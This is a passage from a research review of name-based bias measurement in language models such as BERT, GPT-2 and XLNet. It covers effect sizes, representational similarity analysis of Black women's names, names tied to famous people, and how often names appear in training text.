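Husse and Spitz ran each method on both templates and Reddit comments. For the 32 white and 32 Black names and pleasantness, they got these effect sizes:

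| | BERT, templates | BERT, Reddit | GPT-2, templates | GPT-2, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, sentence vector | .68 | .07 | .38 | .00 |
| SEAT, name's own vector | .81 | .22 | 1.24 | .74 |
| CEAT | .55 | .20 | .55 | .25 |

All six scores fall when Reddit comments replace the templates. Five of the six template scores are above .5, the usual threshold for a medium effect, but only one of the Reddit scores is.

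A wider spread of scores lowers d even if the gap between the groups stays the same, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the names lie closer together. In the earlier example with Nancy, Emily, Latisha and Ebony, the gap was .06 and the standard deviation was .043, so d was 1.39. If each name appears in a different sentence, and the sentences add random variation with a standard deviation of .09, the total standard deviation rises to .10. The gap is still .06, but d drops to .60.

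Gender scores did not always fall when Reddit comments replaced templates. BERT's CEAT score for men's and women's names with career and family words was .30 with templates and .35 with Reddit comments. Real comments about John or Amy often include "he" or "she", which may widen the gap between men's and women's names enough to offset the extra variation.

GPT-2's CEAT score on the gender test fell from .34 in the original results to .03 in Husse and Spitz's, a larger change than the marginal difference they describe between the two sets of scores. On the racial test, BERT's score fell from .31 to .20 and GPT-2's rose from .09 to .25, putting GPT-2 above BERT.

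### The choice of vector and of measure

Sentence vectors gave smaller effects and fewer significant ones than word vectors, so Husse and Spitz recommend using the vector of the word itself. They also report that, for a word in several pieces, it makes no apparent difference whether one takes the first piece, the last piece or the average. Their CEAT scores on Reddit comments support this for some names only:

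| | BERT: first, last, average | GPT-2: first, last, average |
|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names, career and family | .37, .35, .35 | .02, .03, .03 |
| White and Black names, pleasantness | .22, .15, .20 | .37, .09, .25 |
| White men's and Black women's names, survey words | .17, .89, .54 | 1.17, .00, .48 |

The gender test uses names like John and Amy, which tokenizers tend to keep whole. When a name is kept whole, its first piece, last piece and average are the same vector. The test of Black women's names includes Lakisha, Nichelle and Shereen, which tokenizers are more likely to split. In GPT-2, the result of this test ranges from no effect to a very large one. Some of the survey words, such as "unintelligent", are also likely to be split, so the names may not be the only cause of this range.

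The two studies got different results for Black women's names in GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan found −.19, while Husse and Spitz found .48. Husse and Spitz attribute the change of sign to their use of "fried-chicken" from the survey list, which Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken". But Guo and Caliskan used the vector for the last piece of each word, and in the same table Husse and Spitz get .00 with that vector. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the choice of vector.

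Husse and Spitz also tried a method that replaces cosine similarity with word probabilities. Kurita and colleagues had introduced it in 2019 for BERT, which can predict a masked word from the words on both sides. For the sentence "Latisha is filthy", the method masks the name and records the probability that BERT gives to "Latisha". It then masks "filthy" as well, records the probability of "Latisha" again, and divides the first probability by the second. A ratio above 1 means that "filthy" makes the name more likely. The score compares the logarithms of these ratios for white and Black names, and the effect size compares those scores for pleasant and unpleasant words.

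The probability-based method gave an effect of .43 for the full lists of names in templates, in the same direction as cosine similarity. It gave .91 when the words "white" and "black" replaced the names, as in the original study. It gave no result for names in Reddit comments, because the probabilities of rare names were too small for the software to handle. Husse and Spitz therefore consider cosine similarity more reliable, though they tested only one probability-based method.

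With cosine similarity, BERT's CEAT score for white and Black names was .20 on the full word lists, but −.17 when Husse and Spitz kept only words that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The apparent preference for white names thus depended on including words that the tokenizer splits.

### What one effect size can support

A published effect of .81 for BERT supports only the claim that, in those templates, the top-layer vectors of those white names are more strongly associated with the chosen pleasant words than those of the Black names. It is weak evidence about other sentences, since the same names gave an effect of .22 in sentences from Reddit.

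It also can't establish which of two models is more biased, because the ranking again depends on which vector is used. With templates, BERT scores higher than GPT-2 on sentence vectors, but GPT-2 scores higher on the vectors of the names themselves. The methods also give different rankings of the associations within one model. Across the eight tests that Husse and Spitz ran on BERT, scores from sentence vectors and from word vectors had a correlation of −.44.

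Race may not fully explain the effect. Husse and Spitz replaced the names with group terms such as "Polish American" and "Nigerian American". With the word's own vector in templates, BERT's effect went from .81 to −.45 and GPT-2's from 1.24 to .43. The group terms are an imperfect substitute because they are longer than names and bring in associations with particular countries. Still, given this difference, other properties of the names, such as their frequency or how the tokenizer splits them, could account for part of the effect.

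A score near zero does not prove that a model is neutral either. Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a penalty for high WEAT scores, which lowered its racial WEAT score from .21 to almost exactly zero. They then compared the likelihood the model assigned to sentences about anger, fear, sadness and joy with white and with Black names. For all four emotions, the likelihood was still significantly higher with Black names. In another test, which scored only the words for the two groups in context, the number of emotions with a significant difference rose from one to three.

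### XLNet and T5

Few association tests with names cover XLNet. Silva and colleagues ran WEAT on XLNet, BERT and GPT-2. For race, they found effects of −.17 in the base-sized XLNet and −.03 in the large one, compared with −.22 in the cased BERT-base and .46 in the smallest GPT-2. For gender with career and family words, the two XLNet models scored .60 and .16. The large XLNet's near-zero racial score again contrasts with the sentence test, where the model significantly favored Black names for all four emotions. Silva and colleagues suspect that split names distort WEAT. They give the example of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, whose tokenizer cuts Nichelle into "niche" and "lle". The average of those two vectors may not represent a name at all.

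Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, included XLNet in a broader study of social bias. Instead of combining many effect sizes, they averaged each word's vectors over 20 Wikipedia sentences and measured bias once. For the 12-layer models, two measures of gender bias in professions disagreed sharply about GPT-2:

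| | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the words for both genders | .32 | .74 | .34 |
| Difference between the cosines for the two genders | .025 | .006 | .042 |

GPT-2 is the most biased model by the first measure and the least biased by the second. The first measure is high whenever all of a model's vectors point in similar directions, even if the professions are equally close to both genders, so the second is better at detecting a difference between groups. By the second measure, XLNet has the largest gender bias of the three.

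None of these studies included T5, so Wolfe and Caliskan's appears to be the only association test with first names on that model.

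## How BERT represents the names of Black women

Researchers who run association tests with Black women's names assume that the model's vectors for them carry some information about race and gender. If the vector for Keisha is no closer to "woman" than the vector for Jamal, a difference between Keisha and Emily may have little to do with Black women. Lepori (2020) checked this assumption for BERT in *Unequal Representations*. He considered stereotype tests, such as Tan and Celis's, an indirect way to find differences between groups, because a model can represent two groups differently without associating either with a stereotype.

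### Representational similarity analysis

Lepori's method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computer models of the brain. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues divide it into three steps in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023). The researcher measures how much the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, calculates the differences each model predicts, and checks which model's predictions are closest. Lepori used BERT's vectors in place of the brain responses and two deliberately simple hypotheses in place of the models. Each hypothesis links a concept, such as "female", to only one of two groups of names.

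The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 10 names at random from each group and 10 words for the concept.
2. For each of the 435 pairs among these 30 items, compute the dissimilarity of the two vectors, which is 1 minus Spearman's rho between their entries.
3. Build an idealized matrix for each hypothesis. In the first, the concept words belong with group 1, so the dissimilarity is 0 between any two of these items and 1 between any of them and a name from group 2. In the second, the concept words belong with group 2.
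4. Correlate the 435 measured dissimilarities with each idealized matrix, again using Spearman's rho. This correlation is the matrix's fit.
5. Repeat all this for 100 random samples, and use a sign test to check whether one matrix fits better more often than chance would explain.

With two names per group and one concept word, the idealized matrix that links "woman" to the women's names looks like this:

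| | Keisha | Latisha | Jamal | Tyrone | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisha | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latisha | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jamal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tyrone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other matrix differs only in the row and column for "woman", which have a 1 for Keisha and Latisha and a 0 for Jamal and Tyrone.

Suppose a model's dissimilarities are .20 between Keisha and Latisha, .25 between Jamal and Tyrone, and .30 to .45 for the four pairs that combine a woman's name with a man's. The word "woman" is further from all the names, at .60 and .65 from the women's names and .70 and .75 from the men's. The first matrix then has a fit of .28 and the second a fit of .00. Neither fit is good, but the first is better because "woman" is a little closer to the women's names.

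Lepori and McCoy (2020), who use the same method to study grammar in *Picking BERT's Brain*, explain that such extreme hypotheses are almost certainly wrong, so only the difference between the two fits matters. The two matrices agree about every pair of names, so this difference depends only on whether the concept words are closer to one group or the other. With 10 concept words and 10 names in each group, a difference of .10 means that the concept words' pairs with one group rank, on average, about 27 places closer in the list of 435 pairs than their pairs with the other.

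### Female words and Black women's names

Lepori took his names from a list that Latanya Sweeney compiled for a 2013 study of online advertising, drawing largely on studies of birth records in Massachusetts and California. He removed Diamond, Precious, Kenya and Ebony because they have other meanings, which left 13 Black women's names, including Aisha, Latoya and Shanice. He then cut the other three groups to 13 names each. The concept words were 11 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "aunt".

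The table gives the fit of two matrices, one linking the female words to the women's names and the other linking them to the men's names. BERT here is the cased version of BERT-base.

| | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Black names | .375 | .176 |
| BERT, Black names | .116 | .323 |
| BERT, white names | .373 | .020 |

(These are corrected figures. The originally published ones came from a slightly different list of female words, and the correction did not change Lepori's conclusions.)

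In BERT, the female words are closer to Black men's names, such as Jamal, than to Black women's names, such as Keisha, by an average of about 56 places out of 435. As expected, they are closer to white women's names, such as Emily, than to white men's names, such as Greg, by about 96 places.

GloVe's vectors for the same Black names reflect gender as expected, so ordinary text contains enough information to tell that Keisha is a woman's name. The comparison is imperfect because Lepori's GloVe vectors came from Wikipedia and newswire, and BERT's training text included no newswire. GloVe also has a separate vector for each of these names, while BERT builds many of them from pieces.

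All the differences are significant at the .001 level, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A two-sided sign test reaches that level if 67 of the 100 samples differ in the same direction. The samples also overlap. If no name appears twice in a sample, any two samples of 10 from the same 13 names share at least seven. The test therefore shows that the result does not depend on which three names each sample leaves out, but it can't show that the result would hold for other Black women's names. Schütt and colleagues point out that a conclusion about new stimuli requires a test that treats the stimuli as a random sample, and they developed such tests for this method.

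### From names to phrases

Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names are "semantically impoverished" and stopped using names to study intersectional bias in BERT, meaning bias specific to a combination such as Black and female. He had planned to test whether Black women's names are less strongly linked to "female" than white women's names are, and less strongly linked to "Black" than Black men's names are. Stopping was sensible because if a model's vectors don't place Black women's names closer than men's names to female words, a weak link to "female" could simply mean that the vectors are poor.

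GloVe had passed the check, so he ran both tests on its vectors. The female words fitted white women's names far better than Black women's (.669 against .091). The words for "Black" fitted Black men's names better than Black women's (.298 against .174). Ten of the 12 words for "Black" were country names, such as Haiti and Nigeria, so the second result may partly reflect which names appear in news about those countries. Malik and Hakim, for example, are common in much of the Muslim world.

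For BERT, Lepori replaced the names with phrases in May and colleagues' simple sentence templates and switched to the uncased BERT-base. In the first test, Lepori took the vectors for "Black" and "White" from sentences such as "The Black woman is here", where the vector for "Black" can include information from "woman". Lepori compared these vectors with those of words such as "woman" and "girl" in sentences that don't mention race. The fit was .050 for "Black" and .110 for "White".

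In the second test, Lepori compared the vectors of "woman" and "man" in phrases such as "Black woman" and "Black man" with the vector of "Black" in "Black person". The fit was .253 for women and .289 for men. He interprets the two results to mean that BERT represents "female" as implicitly white and "Black" as implicitly male.

Both differences are small, at about 16 and 10 places out of 435. Lepori also did not repeat the first test with "man" and "boy" as a control, so the result may only show that "White" is closer than "Black" to words for people in general. The phrases contain only common words, though, so these results can't be a side effect of how BERT splits names.

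### Whether splitting explains the result

BERT splits some names into pieces, which could well explain the result for names. It rarely keeps Black women's names whole, and Lepori does not report, in the paper or its appendix, how he turned the pieces into one vector or which layer the vectors came from. He and McCoy used the last layer in their study of grammar.

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, measured how splitting affects similarity for ordinary nouns and verbs. They used the uncased BERT-base and three related models, and compared pairs in which the tokenizer split neither word, one word or both. They chose the pairs so that all three types had the same distribution of actual similarity in meaning, judged by the words' positions in the lexical database WordNet. Even so, BERT's similarities were clearly highest when both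 words were split, and tended to be lowest when only one was. They advise against comparing similarities from different types of pairs.

Lepori's test may do that. The female words are common enough that BERT should keep them whole, so pairing a split name with "woman" gives the type of pair that tends to have the lowest similarity. If BERT splits more of the 13 women's names than of the 13 men's, the women's names will tend to be further from any whole word, including "man" and "table". Testing the names against male words would have shown whether this was happening. If Black women's names were also further than Black men's from the male words, splitting or rarity would probably be the explanation. Lepori reports neither this test nor a count of split names, so it is unclear whether splitting or rarity explains the result.

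The names and female words in this test were single words without sentences around them, which may have made matters worse. Garí Soler and colleagues measured how well BERT's similarities between nouns with one meaning correlated with WordNet's, with and without surrounding sentences. Without sentences, the correlation for pairs of whole words fell from .52 to .37–.43, depending on how common the words were. For pairs with one split word, it fell from .44–.49 to .24–.29. They also found that similarity estimates for pairs with split words are mostly poorer in the early layers and catch up in later ones, so the layer used in this test, which is unreported, also matters.

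### A second study of the same model

Jiang and Fellbaum (2020), in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, reached a similar result with the same cased BERT but a different method and a different list of 13 names per group. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction cleanly separated women's names from men's among white names, but neither of the first two directions did so among Black names.

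They also found the main direction of variation among "he", "him", "she" and "her", and compared it with the main directions for the names:

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Pronouns and white names | .50 |
| Pronouns and Black names | −.03 |
| White names and Black names | −.02 |

In a space with 768 dimensions, like BERT's, two random directions typically have a cosine within about .04 of zero. The main difference among Black names in BERT therefore has no visible connection with the difference between "he" and "she". Gender could still account for a smaller part of the variation in these vectors. The largest part might be the difference between names that the tokenizer splits and names that it keeps whole.

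Jiang and Fellbaum got a more telling result when they placed all the names along the pronoun direction, which does not depend on how the names vary among themselves. White women's names fell on the female side, and both white and Black men's names fell on the male side. Only Black women's names did not line up with their pronouns. This agrees with Lepori's finding and makes it less likely that his choice of names or measure produced it. But both studies used the same model and therefore the same tokenizer, so the way it splits names could have affected both results.

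### What a poor fit leaves open

Lepori notes that his method, like the association tests, can show a bias but can't rule one out. The same limit applies to his claim that the vectors for Black women's names are impoverished, because he is claiming that something is absent. The test shows that, overall, female words are closer to Black men's names. But each comparison uses all 768 entries of a vector at once, so a few entries could encode gender without changing the result much.

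A classifier trained to predict gender from the vectors could find such information. Lepori and McCoy consider classifiers suited to testing whether a vector contains some information at all, and representational similarity analysis suited to testing how prominent that information is. Lepori's study of names did not include a classifier.

In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) trained a classifier to identify gender from the contextual embeddings of names in Llama2-7B, a much later model than BERT. They used 80 names, each strongly associated with one race and one gender, and placed them in 30 film dialogues. The classifier's accuracy was 96.4 percent for Black names, 99.9 percent for white names and 80.5 percent for Hispanic names. For Asian names it was only 53.3 percent, no better than always guessing the more common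 gender. Lepori's result for BERT therefore can't be assumed to hold for later models, where the embeddings of another group's names may be the ones with little information about gender. The two findings don't contradict each other, because both the model and the method are different.

Gender directions based on ordinary words also predict the gender of names in newer models. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used pairs such as "she" and "he" to derive a gender direction in each of four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. A name's position along this direction alone predicted its majority gender with 68 to 81 percent accuracy. The 470 names included many ambiguous ones, which lowers accuracy. The results also combine four racial groups, so accuracy could be lower for Black women's names.

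Current models do well at identifying the race and gender associated with a name when researchers ask directly. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models matched the intended race in every rating and gave unanimous answers on gender for 93 percent of the names.

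## First names tied to famous people in GPT-2 and XLNet

In some models, a first name may represent one particular person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, call this grounding. For example, a model grounds "Donald" if it treats the name alone as a reference to Donald Trump, even in a sentence that could be about anyone. Comparisons of name groups assume instead that each name represents the people who usually have it.

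The four experiments cover four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of XLNet, and several other models, but not T5. XLNet is the only model in all four experiments.

### Predicting the surname

Shwartz and colleagues collected the first names of people who were prominent in US news in 2018 and of influential historical figures. They gave each model the name alone or at the end of one of three prompts:

- "A new report from CNN says that Donald"
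- "A newly published biography of Donald"
- "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald"

The table gives the percentage of names for which the model's most likely continuation was the famous person's surname. All columns except the last are for people in the news.

| | Name alone | News | Biography | Best friend | Average | Historical figures, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 22.5 | 63.4 | 50.7 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
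| GPT2-XL, largest | 50.7 | 62.0 | 45.1 | 21.1 | 44.7 | 33.6 |
| XLNet-base | 4.2 | 33.8 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| XLNet-large | 11.3 | 40.8 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| Transformer-XL | 14.1 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 17.2 |

GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of .71 after "Donald" alone and .99 in the news prompt. The news result is unsurprising, since a CNN report that mentions a Donald probably does mean Trump. A best friend is much less likely to be a famous person, yet in the best-friend prompt the model still gave "Trump" a probability of .34 after "Donald" and "Clinton" a probability of .47 after "Hillary".

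The percentages count only the most probable continuation, even when its probability is low. Given only "Richard", GPT2-XL generated the name of the white supremacist Richard B. Spencer, but the initial "B", which came first, had a probability of only .02. The measure can also miss a name's tie to a famous person, because a text about Hillary Clinton may just call her Hillary.

A first name seems to be tied more strongly to one famous person when fewer other people share it. Elizabeth ranked 5th among names in the 1990 census and Marco 363rd. US news outlets mentioned Elizabeth Warren and Marco Rubio about equally often in 2018, roughly 58,000 and 56,000 times. Given the first name alone, GPT2-XL's top prediction after "Marco" was "Rubio" (.15), but after "Elizabeth" it was a comma. The famous person can also change with the context. In the biography prompt, "Marco" led to "Polo" (.68).

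The differences between models largely follow their training text. GPT and the smallest GPT-2 have nearly the same size and design, but GPT was trained on fiction and GPT-2 on web pages, including news. GPT produced the surnames of people in the news in 5.3 percent of cases and GPT-2 in 38.0 percent. Transformer-XL was trained on Wikipedia and did far better with historical figures than with people in the news. XLNet-base scored 33.8 percent on the news prompt, well above GPT and Transformer-XL, which fits its developers' statement that the released version was also trained on newswire and web text.

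GPT-2's figures may even be too low. Wolfe and Caliskan note that its training text comes from web links dated no later than December 2017, and some people on the list, such as Christine Blasey Ford, became famous in 2018.

The rate also rises with model size, mostly when the model gets the name alone. For people in the news, it rises from 22.5 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 50.7 percent in the largest, GPT2-XL. The association tests on GPT-2 mostly used the smallest version, so the GPT2-XL figures overstate the problem for those tests.

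### Text generated about each name

In the second experiment, Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue the phrase "[name] is a" 50 times for each of the most common US first names and the first names of people in the news. They removed the name from each text and trained a classifier to tell which of two names the text was about, for every pair of same-gender names. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall and is about .5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

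For GPT2-XL, the average score over all names was .55, so texts about most names were hard to tell apart. But Bernie scored .97, Donald .92, Hillary .87 and Barack .83. A name can also score high without belonging to a famous person. Virginia (.77) and Irma (.74) did, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane.

XLNet's results are harder to interpret. In XLNet-base, the most recognizable names were Grace, Rose and Martha, and the first two are also ordinary words. Shwartz and colleagues repeated the test with shorter and longer texts and describe the results as highly consistent, which is true of GPT-2, where Bernie, Donald and Hillary stay near the top. But in XLNet-large, the ten most recognizable names in 150-token texts are all different from the ten in 300-token texts, so those lists may be mostly noise.

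In the third experiment, a program rated the sentiment of the same texts. For the smallest GPT-2, the average negativity score was .34, with a standard deviation of .07 between names. Bernie scored .62, Donald .59 and Hillary .55, about three to four standard deviations above the average. The most negative text for Hillary begins by calling her "a most reckless candidate", so it is plainly about the politician.

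Fame does not explain every negative score. The most negative name in GPT2-XL was Alice (.62), ahead of Donald (.55), and no Alice was on the list of people in the news. GPT, which was trained on fiction, averaged .69 across all names, which is more negative than Donald's score in GPT2-XL. XLNet's averages were lower, at .24 for the base model and .15 for the large one, but Hillary was still among the ten most negative names in XLNet-base, at .36.

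### Swapping names in reading-comprehension questions

The fourth experiment tested whether such associations affect a model's answers. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short passages, each about two people and paired with a question that the passage answers. In one passage, one person is good with technology, the other is a Luddite, and the question is who is more likely to use a personal server for email.

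Suppose a passage describes two women, Hillary and Susan, one of whom is good with technology. A model that relies on the passage picks the woman who is good with technology, even after the names are swapped. If the model instead connects Hillary with Clinton's private email server, it may pick Hillary both times. The researchers counted how often swapping the names changed which role the model chose.

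They tested XLNet and RoBERTa after training them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some versions of RoBERTa were also trained on RACE, a set of school exam questions, or on Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two candidates to fill a blank, instead of SQuAD. All figures are percentages:

| | Correct answers | Answers changed by the swap | The same, in the five most affected passages |
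|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-base, SQuAD | 54.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 |
| XLNet-large, SQuAD | 82.9 | 14.8 | 54.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD | 82.2 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, RACE then SQuAD | 87.9 | 7.7 | 33.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, Winogrande | 90.5 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, RACE then Winogrande | 96.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

XLNet-base's low rate does not show that it handles names better than XLNet-large. XLNet-base was right only about half the time, so its answers may often have depended on neither the passage nor the names. A model that always picked the first person mentioned, for example, would never change its answer.

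The changed answers also don't all come from famous people's names. Of the five names most often involved in XLNet-large (Emily, Irma, Thomas, Jennifer and Christine), only Christine was on the list of people in the news. The explanation fits RoBERTa-large better, where Hillary was far ahead at 34.6 percent.

*What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian, Jain et al., 2020) found almost no such effect in BERT on SQuAD itself, where replacing people's names lowered BERT's score from 82.0 to 81.9. The swap test probably shows a larger effect because its passages always offer two people as possible answers, while many SQuAD questions have only one plausible answer. BERT was much less stable at working out which expressions in a document refer to the same person. Its output stayed the same across 50 replacement names in only 13 percent of documents.

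### Why further training can weaken the link

Models trained on Winogrande did best in the swap test. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that its many generic uses of names taught the model to disregard whom a name might refer to. If Donald and Kevin are equally likely to be the right answer, knowing about Trump does not help, so the model learns to use the rest of the sentence. Training on RACE first also reduced the share of changed answers, from 9.8 to 7.7 percent with SQuAD, though the share rose slightly in the five most affected passages. Shwartz and colleagues did not test this on XLNet or GPT-2.

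Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for this explanation in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*. They trained BERT on five datasets and replaced the people's names in the test questions and passages with other US names. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on SQuAD, where annotators had marked the answers in the passages. It fell by 19.0 points on TriviaQA, where questions are matched to web text automatically, so the passage may not contain the evidence for the answer. A model trained on such passages does better if it remembers facts about famous people. However, part of the drop comes from unfamiliar replacement names, and larger models were no more robust.

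Further training does not reliably remove the effects of first names in general. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, compared the 200 most and 200 least common US names in questions about social situations. Training BERT on such questions removed a significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, but its answers were still less consistent for the rare names. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, spread names from different groups evenly over BERT's training questions and still found large differences in how BERT treated the names.

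### A few famous names in a group's average

Shwartz and colleagues note that they did not compare races and that their list of common names over-represents stereotypically white and Western ones. Their findings still matter for studies that do compare races, because a difference between two groups may come from a few names.

Suppose two groups have ten names each. Every name has an association score of .10, except for two in the second group that score −.10 because the model associates them with disliked public figures. The second group's average is then .06, compared with .10 for the first. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the model associates the second group as a whole less strongly with pleasant words, although eight of its ten names score the same as those in the first group.

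This error could go in either direction. Many of the politicians whose names drew negative text from GPT-2 are white, so their names could lower the average for white names and hide a bias against Black ones. But the comparison of Marco and Elizabeth suggests that one person can dominate a rare name more easily than a common one, and many Black names in the association tests are rare. Nichelle is one of them, and much of what a model has learned about it may come from text about the *Star Trek* actor Nichelle Nichols.

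The famous people a model ties to a name also depend on when its training text was collected. Jamal, a name often used in tests to represent Black men, was on the 2018 news list because of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents killed him that October, after GPT-2's training text was collected, but models trained later may connect the name with his murder.

Results in the study's appendix suggest that fame may not fully explain which names are most negative. The appendix repeats the sentiment test with other settings, and the most negative names in these runs include several Black names that are missing from the published name lists. Lakisha was the most negative name in Transformer-XL in two of the three new runs, scoring .33 and .29 against averages of .10 and .09. Tyrone and Jermaine were among the ten most negative names in the smallest GPT-2 in one run. None of these names belongs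 to anyone as prominent as Donald Trump. The paper lists only the ten most negative names for each model, which is too few to compare groups.

### Guarding against famous names

A famous person can affect a name's score if the sentence given to the model is about that person, or if the model learned to connect the name with them in training. The first problem is easy to prevent. Wolfe and Caliskan removed Reddit sentences that named public figures, such as "Taylor Swift", and put every name into the same remaining sentences. This does not remove connections learned in training. For example, GPT2-XL connected "Donald" with Trump even in a sentence about a best friend.

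Researchers can reduce the harm from learned connections by checking whether a result depends on any single name. *AgentFairBench* uses five names for each combination of race and gender and repeats the analysis with each name left out in turn. In the example above, leaving out one of the two unusual names would raise the second group's average from .06 to .08. This would reveal that name's influence, but the other unusual name would still cause part of the false difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) adds a statistical model in which each name can differ from its group, but notes that five pairs of names per group provide little information about individual names.

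Researchers can also test famous names directly. *Characterizing Bias* (2025), a study of how models choose between Chinese names, looked at two that belong to celebrities. One model, Baichuan-2, picked each of them less than 1 percent of the time, when an even choice would have given 5 percent. Fame did not make the model favor these two names, but the result might differ for other celebrities' names.

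Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, ran a much larger test on three current models. They gave 995 celebrities' full names to ordinary people in short texts and compared the results with those for control names, some of which kept only the celebrity's first name. When the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the famous name than for an unrelated one. When the text gave a different occupation, none of the three models chose the celebrity's. When an applicant's profile contained little else, famous full names raised ratings of leadership ability by 0.22 and 0.28 points out of ten in two of the models. A full name identifies one person much more clearly than a first name does, so these figures can't be applied to tests that use first names alone.

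Matching names on how many people have them does not control for fame. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) match names on frequency, length and several other properties, but acknowledge that they cannot observe how much text about each name a model was trained on. Hillary ranked only 788th in the 1990 census, and an equally rare name without a famous bearer would count as a match.

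## How common names are in the training text and how they are split

How common a name is among people is a poor guide to how often it appears in a model's training text. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore counted how often their 3,757 first names appear in copies of the four models' training texts, then recorded which names each tokenizer keeps as a single token.

### How the list and the counts came about

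The list comes from 2.66 million first-name entries in mortgage applications, with 91,526 different names. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, kept a name only if at least 30 applicants had it, or at least 15 if all of them belonged to the same racial group. This left 4,250 names, which cover 92 percent of the entries but less than 5 percent of the different names. Wolfe and Caliskan dropped the only Native American name and the only mixed-race one, then matched the rest to the 1990 birth records, which reduced the list to 3,757.

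The cutoff removes more names from small groups. Suppose one in 5,000 members of a group has a certain name. Among a million applicants from that group, 200 have the name, so it stays on the list. Among 100,000 applicants, only 20 have it, so it stays only if nobody from another group shares it. The Black names on the list are therefore mostly the more popular ones.

Few first names are distinctive enough to count as Black. Tzioumis checked his list against 20,000 people who applied to one lender in 2012. For most of the Black applicants, fewer than 20 percent of the people on the list with the same first name were Black. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* compares the mortgage data with the census and finds that the mortgage data include too many white and Asian people and too few Black and Hispanic people. It corrects this by multiplying each group's counts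 by a factor that restores the group's census share. In an invented example, a name with 60 white and 45 Black applicants counts as white, but factors of 0.9 and 2 change the counts to 54 and 90, so the name counts as Black. Wolfe and Caliskan did not make this correction, which probably helps explain why only 69 of their names count as Black.

Wolfe and Caliskan may have undercounted names with more than one common spelling. Tzioumis converted all names to capitals and deleted hyphens and spaces, so DeShawn and Deshawn became one entry. Wolfe and Caliskan don't describe how they restored the original capitalization before counting. If they searched only for Deshawn, they missed every DeShawn. All four tokenizers also treat the two as different strings.

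Most of the original training texts are not public, so Wolfe and Caliskan counted the names in reconstructions:

- For GPT-2, they used OpenWebText, a reconstruction of WebText by other developers.
- For T5, they used an 800-gigabyte reconstruction of C4.
- For BERT, they added the counts from a copy of Wikipedia from September 2017 to those from an open reproduction of BooksCorpus.
- For XLNet, they reused the counts for BERT, which cover only a small part of its training text.

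They describe no step that would separate a name from other uses of the same string. A count for Virginia presumably includes the state.

### Which groups have the most common names

The table gives the size of each group and the median frequency of its names, with half the names occurring more often and half less often. The training texts differ greatly in size, so the frequencies are comparable only within a column.

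| | Names | OpenWebText | BooksCorpus | Wikipedia | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 156 | 1,458 | 378 | 5,660 | 32,257 |
| Black women | 37 | 1,034 | 578 | 1,566 | 16,843 |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 679 | 219 | 3,372 | 13,149 |
| White women | 1,621 | 2,142 | 1,191 | 5,968 | 41,710 |
| Asian men | 263 | 4,172 | 483 | 10,102 | 66,661 |
| Black men | 32 | 12,138 | 2,644 | 21,857 | 125,743 |
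| Hispanic men | 243 | 2,215 | 274 | 8,384 | 30,760 |
| White men | 1,216 | 13,593 | 3,074 | 28,455 | 163,014 |

In every text, men's names are more common than women's names from the same racial group, and white names are more common than other names of the same gender.

Black men's names are the second most common group in all four texts, behind white men's names but ahead of white women's names. Their median is 77 to 89 percent of the median for white men's names and two to six times the median for white women's names. The gap between men's and women's names is much wider among Black names than among white ones. In Wikipedia, the median for men is 14 times the median for women among Black names and about five times among white names. A study that compared Black names with white names without separating them by gender would not show this gap.

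The high median for Black men's names is based on only 32 names, so it lies halfway between the counts of the 16th and 17th. The paper does not list the names. Some may also be surnames or place names, which would raise their counts.

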